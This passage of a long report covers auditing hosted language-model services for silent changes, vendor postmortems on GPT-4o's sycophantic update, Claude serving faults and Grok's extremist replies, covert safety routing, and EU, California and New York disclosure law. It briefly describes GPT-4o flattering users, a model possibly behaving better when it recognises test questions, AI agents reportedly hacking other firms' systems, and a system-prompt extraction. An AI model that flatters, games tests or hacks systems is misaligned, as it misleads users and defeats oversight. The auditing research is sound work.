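- Equality testing could detect a compressed 70B model, but not if the host used it for only 20% of requests and the real one for the rest.

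Newer methods address some of these weaknesses. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer per prompt from the service, which it ranks among many answers from a local copy of the model. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread out evenly. A cheating host would find these single queries harder to spot than the same prompt sent ten times. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers companies that resell access to other developers' models, and includes a way to estimate the share of requests a reseller diverts to a substitute model. *DiFR* (2025) removes most of the randomness by running a trusted copy with the same random seed as the host. It can identify 4-bit compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens of text, but the auditor has to know the seed.

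Cai and colleagues think hardware is the most reliable solution. Some recent Nvidia chips can run a model in a sealed area and certify which code and weights are inside. In their test, this reduced a server's text output by 15% when it handled one request at a time, and by under 3% when it handled 64 at once. A developer could use this to show, without revealing the weights, that its computers had loaded the files that match a published hash. Customers would have to trust the chip maker, and the certificate would not cover a safety classifier running on another machine. The developer would also have to agree to take part, whereas an outsider can run a statistical test without permission.

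### Tracking a service for pennies a year

An audit that costs a dollar becomes expensive when it runs every hour. DailyBench ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day, and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cuts the cost by using the log probabilities that some services return along with their text.

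Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest few. The method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records these log probabilities. They vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because each request shares a processor with other users' requests. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over several replies from each period, then calculates how much these averages changed between periods, on average across tokens. Shuffling the replies between periods, as in equality testing, shows whether the change is larger than chance would produce.

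A change to a model's weights tends to affect its answers to everything, so a meaningless prompt detects the change nearly as well as a relevant one. In tests on small open models, the method detected a single step of further training on one example. It also detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while equality testing detected removal only when half the weights were gone. Hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for equality testing and $332 for a short algebra benchmark.

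Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for a total of more than four months. A 5% threshold would have produced over 200 false alarms a day, so they set a far stricter one. They found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. By their figures, OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together averaged about one change per endpoint every four years, while the other seven providers, which served open-weight models, averaged about one a year. Customers who choose an open model for its stability may therefore not get it when a provider hosts the model.

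Nobody confirmed any of the 37 changes. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details. At least one change was probably trivial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed.

Only 23% of the endpoints that researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned token probabilities. Anthropic's API did not offer them when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025. Providers have a legitimate reason to be careful about sharing these probabilities, since researchers have used them to infer confidential details of a model's design. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes each one-token check more expensive.

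A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that doesn't need probabilities. The researchers set the randomness to its minimum, so a model should give its most likely token every time. For a few prompts, though, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny rounding differences decide between them. The researchers find these prompts by sending thousands of very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. They record 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then regularly collect three more.

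Even a slight change to the model usually breaks the ties. If the two tied answers to each prompt are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 1 in 4 chance of giving the same answer three times in a row to one prompt, but only a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so for all five prompts. Getting the same answer three times on every prompt can therefore be strong evidence of a change, and the test needs only fifteen one-word answers.

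| Method | What the tester needs | Example of a small change it can detect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality testing | Text, and a reference copy or older answers | Compression to 8 bits | Under $1 per audit, or $146 a year if run hourly |
| Probability tracking | Token probabilities | One step of further training | $0.14 a year, hourly |
| Near-tied prompts | Text, with randomness set to its minimum | One step of further training, slightly less reliably | $2.20 a year, hourly |

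The researchers found near-tied prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried. In a separate trial, they watched 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. One occurred because Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one on January 29, according to the company's change log. The method failed for two models on Amazon Bedrock because the service hides their reasoning, so the tester can't see the first word they produce.

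### What the measurements miss

These methods do not distinguish between a new model, a new system prompt and a new type of processor. Chauvin and colleagues argue that any lasting change in the answers can affect research and products, whatever its cause. That is a good reason to investigate a detected change, but a safety auditor also needs to know what caused it. A test that can detect one step of training will also detect many harmless adjustments.

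Tests of safety are much less sensitive. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first compared each model with itself to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. With 35 harmful requests, the test could reliably detect a change in the refusal rate only if it was at least 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison. A drop from refusing 87% of harmful requests to refusing 77% could easily go undetected. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many requests.

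Kaplan also trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. On a test of whether it sought unneeded power or resources, the model showed no detectable change when it could reason before answering. With reasoning off, its rate of acceptable answers was 30 percentage points lower than when the same model was trained only on good advice. It also gave harmful answers to 42% of new medical questions, compared with 2% with reasoning on. Kaplan caused this change deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary updates cause similar changes. But providers do adjust how much their models reason, and an auditor who tests only one setting could miss a serious problem in another. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* proposes a way to check from outside whether a service delivers the reasoning effort a customer pays for.

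A single overall score can also hide changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured several components of a model's bias under a fixed identifier, and one halved while another stayed exactly the same. How often the model reasoned before answering had also changed.

Most outside auditors cannot afford enough queries to measure rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 answers, an audit of 250 answers has about a 2.5% chance of seeing it at least once. To have a good chance of detecting that the rate had doubled, an auditor would need roughly 235,000 answers each from before and after the change. Even an audit of that size could fail if the model recognises test questions and behaves better on them.

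Changes that reach only some users are also hard to find. If a company tests a new version on 1% of its accounts, a researcher with ten accounts has about a 10% chance of being included. Comparisons are harder still when a chatbot remembers earlier conversations, because two people who type the same question are in effect sending different prompts. A researcher can use fresh accounts to get a clean comparison, but the results may not apply to someone with a year of saved chats.

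Most of these tests use an API, although most people use a chatbot. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked Grok 4, xAI's model, to score a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, the scores on Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later, they were all between 70 and 75. The API's average was 24.8 both times, so someone monitoring only the API would have missed the change. The researchers attribute the shift to an undisclosed change in the website's configuration, which fits the evidence, but xAI published nothing to confirm it.

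A dishonest provider could recognise a stream of requests for "x" and send them to the old model, though Chauvin and colleagues think the damage to its reputation if it were caught would outweigh the benefit. Terms of service can also make monitoring difficult, and most of the companies on the Silent Updates Scorecard restrict benchmarking in some way.

### Monitoring alongside a change log

Outside monitoring can partly replace a change log by showing that a service changed and roughly when. It works best for open models, because an auditor can keep the original for comparison. For closed models, an auditor can only compare the service's current answers with earlier ones, and only if somebody saved them before the change. Outside monitoring cannot show why a service changed or which customers the change affected.

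Change logs can also greatly help testers detect changes. When Anthropic added the new safety classifier to Fable 5 in July 2026, a monitor that sent only the prompt "x" would probably have missed the change. Testers could learn from the announcement which requests to try, so anyone who had saved Fable 5's answers to harmless coding requests in June could have measured the rise in refusals.

A change log that identifies what changed also makes the statistics easier. The researcher who tracked 50 prompts on Larch 2 needed a p-value below 0.001 because the answers to any of the 50 might have changed. If the company had reported in an August log that it had altered how the model handles one of those questions, the researcher could have decided, before collecting the September answers, to test only that question. The ordinary 5% threshold would then have applied, and the 200 answers from each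 date would have been enough.

Monitoring also lets outsiders check whether a log is complete, which they can't do by reading it. Together AI's log entry attributed one jump to a change of model. Two of the other seven jumps, at different hosts, may be related to another redirect in the same log, and the researchers offered no explanation for the remaining five. If a provider's log regularly omits changes that outsiders detect, customers have reason to run their own tests before relying on it.

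## Incident reports: what came out after updates went wrong

Outside measurements can show that a service has changed, but rarely why. After some updates went badly, developers published accounts of the cause, what their tests had shown beforehand and how long they took to respond. These accounts include details that outsiders could not have measured and, in most cases, can't check.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

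On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The model's name in the menu stayed the same, as it had through earlier updates to its personality.

OpenAI explained the failure twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, it described how the training had gone wrong and why it had launched the model anyway.

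OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers, the company scores them with several reward signals, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

In an invented example, a user asks a model for an opinion on a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone would favour the honest answer. If the thumbs signal is added at half the weight, the honest answer totals 1.00 and the flattering one 1.05, so training favours flattery.

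OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, including changes to memory and data freshness, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared the results. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, its document on how models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI launched the model because the test results were good, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was weak evidence in this case because people often enjoy flattery, so sycophancy could have improved the result.

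By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some people had used the flattering version for about five days.

Outsiders could discover little of this. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted GPT-4o's system prompt during the episode and compared it with the one in use after the rollback. Such a comparison could show OpenAI's emergency changes to the prompt, but not the main cause, which OpenAI said was in the training.

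OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It admitted that it had not proactively announced the April update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models in future and explain their known limitations.

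### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI described the April update in its model release notes on April 25, listing improvements to memory and to problem-solving in science and mathematics, along with "subtle changes to the way it responds". The entry does not mention flattery because OpenAI did not yet know about it. Users would have learned from a more detailed change log that OpenAI had altered the model's personality, but not that the model had become flattering.

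Since then, OpenAI has announced many small changes. Entries cover a May 2025 edit to GPT-4o's instructions about when to generate images and a friendlier default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026. When OpenAI updated that model again in February, chief executive Sam Altman called it "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). This is better than in August 2024, when OpenAI jokingly described a GPT-4o update as "Bug fixes and performance improvements" and said it was still working out how to describe such differences in detail.

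OpenAI has not always kept that promise. On June 6, 2025, five weeks after making it, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a version of its reasoning model o4-mini because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. It had deployed that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers, but the release notes have no entry for the deployment, so users learned about the update only when OpenAI reversed it. The cuts to GPT-5.2's thinking time on January 10, 2026 appear in an entry dated February 4. One cut was accidental, so OpenAI couldn't announce it before noticing it, but the other two were deliberate.

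OpenAI has been less consistent about known limitations. It kept its promise to disclose them in a June 2025 entry on voice mode, which mentions unexpected changes in pitch and stray sounds that resemble advertisements. But the entries for GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026 and GPT-5.3 Instant on March 16 describe only improvements. Customers can learn from them that a model has changed and what OpenAI was trying to achieve, but not what might have got worse.

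### Three faults in the computers that run Claude

In August and September 2025, Claude's answers got worse although Anthropic had not intended to change any model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three faults in the software that serves Claude to customers.

| Fault | What happened | Models affected | Dates in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long texts | Sonnet 4 | From August 5, with a fix deployed on September 4 |
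| Corrupted output | Servers occasionally chose wildly unlikely words, such as Thai in an English answer | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 |
| Faulty word selection | A shortcut for finding the likeliest next words sometimes dropped the likeliest one | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | August 26 to September 12 |

The misrouting first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers accidentally sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of requests were misrouted.

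About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even if each message has only a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, independent of the others, someone who sends 45 messages has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In practice the harm was less even because the system tended to keep sending a conversation to the same server, so some people got repeated bad answers while others noticed nothing.

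Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked answers by hand and tried changes on small groups of users first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The word-selection fault was especially hard to reproduce, since the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

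Users began to complain in early August. The complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, so Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints surged on August 29, the company did not at first connect them with a change made to its servers that day.

Anthropic released the details in stages. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* reproduced an early notice about a fault in Opus 4.1 that had lasted 56.5 hours. On September 9, Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) recorded a later notice, which said the Sonnet 4 problem affected "a small percentage" of requests. That was a fair description of most of August, but during one hour nearly one request in six was misrouted. Anthropic published the full figures on September 17, the day it marked the incident as resolved on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

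Choosing a fixed snapshot did not protect customers, because the faults were in the servers. Anthropic had kept its promise not to change the weights. Customers who used another host were better protected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud service, and the other two faults affected neither service. Someone who sent the same requests to all three services might have noticed a difference, which would have suggested that the problem was in the servers rather than the model.

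Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations, run them continuously on the live service, and build tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. It also wrote that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders have no way to check this, although the faults it described fit the symptoms well.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Seven months later, in April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed another decline to three changes in Claude Code.

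On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because high sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In its tests, medium had given slightly worse results but much faster replies for most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a message inside the product and reversed it on April 7, after users objected to the loss of quality.

The second change, on March 26, was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour away. A bug made the program delete it again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the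 bug on April 10.

The third was an instruction in the system prompt, added on April 16, to keep final answers under about 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic had found no harm in weeks of internal testing. When it later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company deleted the instruction on April 20.

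Users noticed these problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. The company began investigating user reports in early March but could not reproduce the problems at first. Each change affected different people at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline.

These changes were in Claude Code and did not affect the API, so continuous tests of the servers would have missed them, as would any outside monitor that used the API. The incident therefore does not show that Anthropic broke its September 2025 promise to monitor quality continuously. This time Anthropic promised to run evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, to have more staff use the same version as the public, and to introduce changes gradually if they might reduce quality. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions.

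### Grok and its public prompts

On May 14, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began replying to unrelated posts on the social network X with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed within hours. xAI said the next day that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation early on May 14, bypassing the company's review process. Any tests in that review therefore could not have caught the change. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

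In July, Grok praised Hitler in public replies and called itself "MechaHitler". This time the prompt was public, so outsiders could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims it could support, and that the company deleted that line on July 8.

Four days later, xAI gave a different explanation. It said a change to other code had added old instructions to Grok's prompt for about 16 hours. The instructions told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it echoed extremist posts. xAI said the underlying model was not the cause. It removed the old code and published a new prompt.

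If xAI's explanation is right, the harmful instructions came from code outside the published prompt, so people reading the prompt could find a plausible cause but not the main one. A public prompt log can show when a company changed its wording and what the new wording is, but it doesn't cover the weights, the safety classifiers or anything that other software adds to a request. Readers also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

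Publishing prompts once does not guarantee that the record stays complete. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* reported a change in the Grok website's scores, but xAI published nothing that explained it. Either the cause lay outside the published prompts or the published copy was out of date.

### Answers from a model the user did not choose

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. It said the aim was to respond better to people in distress.

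On September 27, users found that ChatGPT was passing some messages to a model called `gpt-5-chat-safety`, which OpenAI had not documented. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (lex-au) describes how the model was identified from the service's technical data. The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety router. The router worked message by message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

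OpenAI had therefore disclosed the general plan but not when the routing began or which messages it affected. The Decoder pointed out that the September 2 announcement described a safeguard for "acute distress", while Turley's statement covered sensitive and emotional topics in general. Those topics make up a much larger share of ordinary conversation. One subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

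The routing first appears in OpenAI's model release notes on October 3, six days after users found it, in an entry announcing a change to it. OpenAI had updated GPT-5 Instant and said it now handled such conversations as well as the company's slower reasoning model did. To give users faster replies, OpenAI would send those conversations to GPT-5 Instant instead. The entry includes no test results.

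Something similar happened in February 2026 with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. OpenAI considered GPT-5.3-Codex its first model with High hacking ability, so it used classifiers to detect suspicious requests and sent those to the less capable GPT-5.2. In *Cyber Safety*, its guide to these safeguards, OpenAI said it expected them to affect very little traffic and was still refining the notices users would see.

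On February 12, a week after GPT-5.3-Codex launched, a paying user noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that the answers came from `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`, according to the forum discussion *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* that by late April, Codex was displaying a notice when it switched models. Vaughan also describes dozens of reports from developers whose legitimate work had triggered the switch, and notes that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of an account's requests.

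In both cases users found the substitution because the software recorded the name of the model that had actually answered. Fable 5's original hidden restriction on building advanced AI left no such trace, because the same model still answered. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that people learned about it from a paragraph in the 319-page system card. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected 0.03% of traffic, so a tester sending typical requests would have triggered it about once in 3,300 attempts and would have seen only a disappointing answer.

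Anthropic said it hid the restriction because people can probe a safeguard they can see, so a visible one has to be more robust and takes longer to build (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). A hidden one can also be narrower and block fewer harmless requests by mistake. Within about a day of launch, Anthropic apologised for hiding the restriction and warned that the visible replacement might block more harmless requests by mistake.

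### When the change is a retirement

Retiring a hosted model is the most complete change a provider can make to it, and some users find it the most upsetting. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also removed several older models from ChatGPT's menu. OpenAI described the launch as a simplification in its release note and did not mention the removals.

Users objected immediately. Some had treated the older models as friends, therapists or romantic partners (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*), and developers complained about worse performance. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* argued that people had little reason to let OpenAI choose a model for them, because platforms tend to favour whatever is cheapest. It welcomed OpenAI's idea of showing which model had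 answered each request. OpenAI introduced the safety router about six weeks later, but users could see which model had answered only if they asked.

Users' complaints about losing GPT-4o were evidence of a real change that a benchmark score would not measure. Someone who has built a routine around one model's style loses something even if the replacement is more accurate. But the complaints do not show that GPT-5 was a worse model. OpenAI had earlier rolled back a version of GPT-4o for flattering people, and users may have missed its warmth, its agreement with them, or both.

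OpenAI handled later retirements more carefully. It gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice before it finally withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026. In May it gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March, it automatically continued conversations begun on them with GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4, so users who returned to an old chat got a different model with the same history.

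Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also committed to preserving the weights of every such model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interviewing each model about its development and preferences before retiring it. It did so partly out of concern for users who value a particular model and for the models' possible welfare.

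Preserving the weights could also help with accountability, because Anthropic could let an assessor rerun an old test years later, for example to check whether a system card was accurate. The assessor would also need the prompts, classifiers and serving software from that time to reproduce what customers had used.

### Which checks would have caught these changes

| Incident | Detailed change log | Rerunning evaluations | Gradual rollout | Outside monitoring |
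|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | No, because OpenAI did not know about the fault | Only with a new test for sycophancy | Probably not, because trial users liked the update | Yes, with questions that invite flattery |
| Faults in serving Claude | Only by helping users match complaints to dates | No, because the existing tests missed them | No, because Anthropic already used small trials | Difficult before August 29, easier afterwards |
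| Changes to Claude Code | Yes for the reasoning setting and the prompt, but not for the bug | Yes for the prompt, with a broader set of tests | Probably, with enough time between steps | Only by testing Claude Code itself |
| Grok in May | Yes, if it included unauthorised edits | Yes, if nobody could bypass the tests | Probably | Yes, within hours |
| Grok in July | Only if it covered text added by other code | Yes, with hostile posts as prompts | Probably | Yes, within hours |
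| Routing in ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | No, because the models themselves had not changed | No, because OpenAI intended the switch | Yes, by checking which model answered |

A change log works best for deliberate changes, such as the routing. For accidents, it is mainly useful as a list of possible causes. If Anthropic had published the date of its August 29 server change, users who saw worse answers that day might have connected the two before the company did.

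Rerunning old evaluations helps only if they measure what went wrong. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and Anthropic found the effect of its shorter answers only after it broadened its tests. Gradual rollout limits the number of people harmed, but it also depends on the company recognising the harm in a small sample. In April 2025, OpenAI took the results from its small sample as a reason to go ahead.

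Outside monitoring looks like the most reliable check in the table partly because nearly all of these cases became public after users noticed something. The list therefore leaves out changes that nobody noticed. It also overrepresents companies that publish explanations. Anthropic wrote two of the most detailed accounts here, and a rival that had more faults but published no postmortems would look better.

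Users are especially unlikely to complain about some changes. If an update makes a model slightly more willing to help with a dangerous request, the person who benefits has no reason to report it. If an update removes a warning from a medical answer, most readers won't know it was ever there. Users can also mistake a rare fault for bad luck. The misrouting of Sonnet 4 continued at a low rate for more than three weeks before an unrelated change made it too common to miss. Without that change, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find it.

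According to the postmortem, Anthropic discovered in December 2024 that its servers sometimes dropped the most likely next word when customers had turned randomness off, and it added a workaround. It described the fault publicly nine months later, after it had removed the workaround and so exposed the bug that affected Haiku 3.5.

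## Law: what must be disclosed at release and after a change

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to write their accounts of failed updates and decided what to include. Three laws limit that choice. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on January 1, 2027. All three set clearer duties for launching a model than for changing it later.

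### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation and keep it current, give part of it to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

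The Act states these duties briefly, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can follow the Code or show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to documenting each model on a standard form that covers its versions, release dates, size, training and distribution channels. They must update the form when something relevant changes and keep earlier versions of the form for ten years. These records come close to the version history that outside researchers lack, but the AI Office and national authorities see them only on request. Companies that build on the model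 get some of the fields, and the Code encourages but does not require providers to publish any of the information.

For models with systemic risk, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) adds a Safety and Security Model Report. In this report, the provider explains why it considers the risks acceptable, gives its evidence, describes the versions on the market and how their safeguards differ, and supplies the system prompt. A report on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, for instance, should set out how the two configurations differ. The report is due to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market. The office can allow a provider acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the provider sends an interim report first.

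The provider must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The Code's examples include:

- a material change in what the model can do, through further training, new tools or more computing per answer
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into products
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
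- new evidence that undermines the original tests.

If the provider itself plans the change, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Each update carries a version number, a date and a change log explaining what is different and why.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these providers. It can demand documents, test models, order a provider to restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to test matters most for the chain of custody. It covers a model's internals as well as its public interface, so the AI Office could check whether the model on the company's servers is the version described in its Model Report, which the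 public cannot do.

The first use of these powers concerns safety incidents, not updates. In October 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered this conduct, with some arguing that its research exemption applies to this kind of testing. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

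### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders often can't tell whether a model is covered. The legislature anticipated this problem and told the state's Department of Technology to consider, when recommending new definitions, whether people outside the company could verify them.

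A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. Developers can meet these requirements by publishing a system card that contains all this information.

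The list does not include a snapshot identifier, so a company can comply while leaving readers unable to tell which version it tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 card, published before the law existed, left readers in that position. A California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk, but the quality of the explanation is up to them.

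A "catastrophic" risk here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. This definition would not have covered the flattering version of GPT-4o.

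The definition of "deploy" is broad. It means making a model available to any third party for use, so a preview for a few vetted partners counts unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Many of Anthropic's Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for several weeks before the company published the model's system card on April 7. If the model was over the compute threshold, the card was due earlier if those partners were mainly using the model to repair their own software, but not if they were mainly evaluating it for Anthropic. The public record doesn't show which use was the main one.

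Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. They must publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the law does not define "material modification". This requirement is still the closest SB 53 comes to a compulsory change log, but it covers changes to the company's safety framework rather than to its models.

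Developers may redact information where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

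A violation can cost up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish the basic report but faces no fine under this clause if it doesn't.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025 and negotiated amendments to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The amendments replaced most of the original text. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) shows that they adopted California's transparency report requirement, which the first version lacked, and California's definition of catastrophic risk.

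The amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches SB 53 almost word for word on what a developer must publish and when. It differs mainly in enforcement. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and renew it every two years. A new state office can write further rules, including extra publication requirements. This power could matter most for updates, because the office could require a snapshot identifier or a log of safeguard changes without new legislation.

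The office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Neither New York nor California requires an independent audit. Illinois will require one from 2027, Chip Dispatch notes. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) describes an unenacted New York proposal for audits by state-licensed firms.

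### What counts as a change

Under the EU's Code, a provider must revise its report if a change materially weakens its argument that the model is acceptably safe. California and New York require a public report when a model is "substantially modified", but neither defines the phrase. Instead, each large developer must explain in its own framework how it decides whether a change qualifies, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to publish a report.

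Suppose the makers of Larch 2 are a large developer, the model is over every compute threshold, and they have signed the EU's Code.

| What the company does | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
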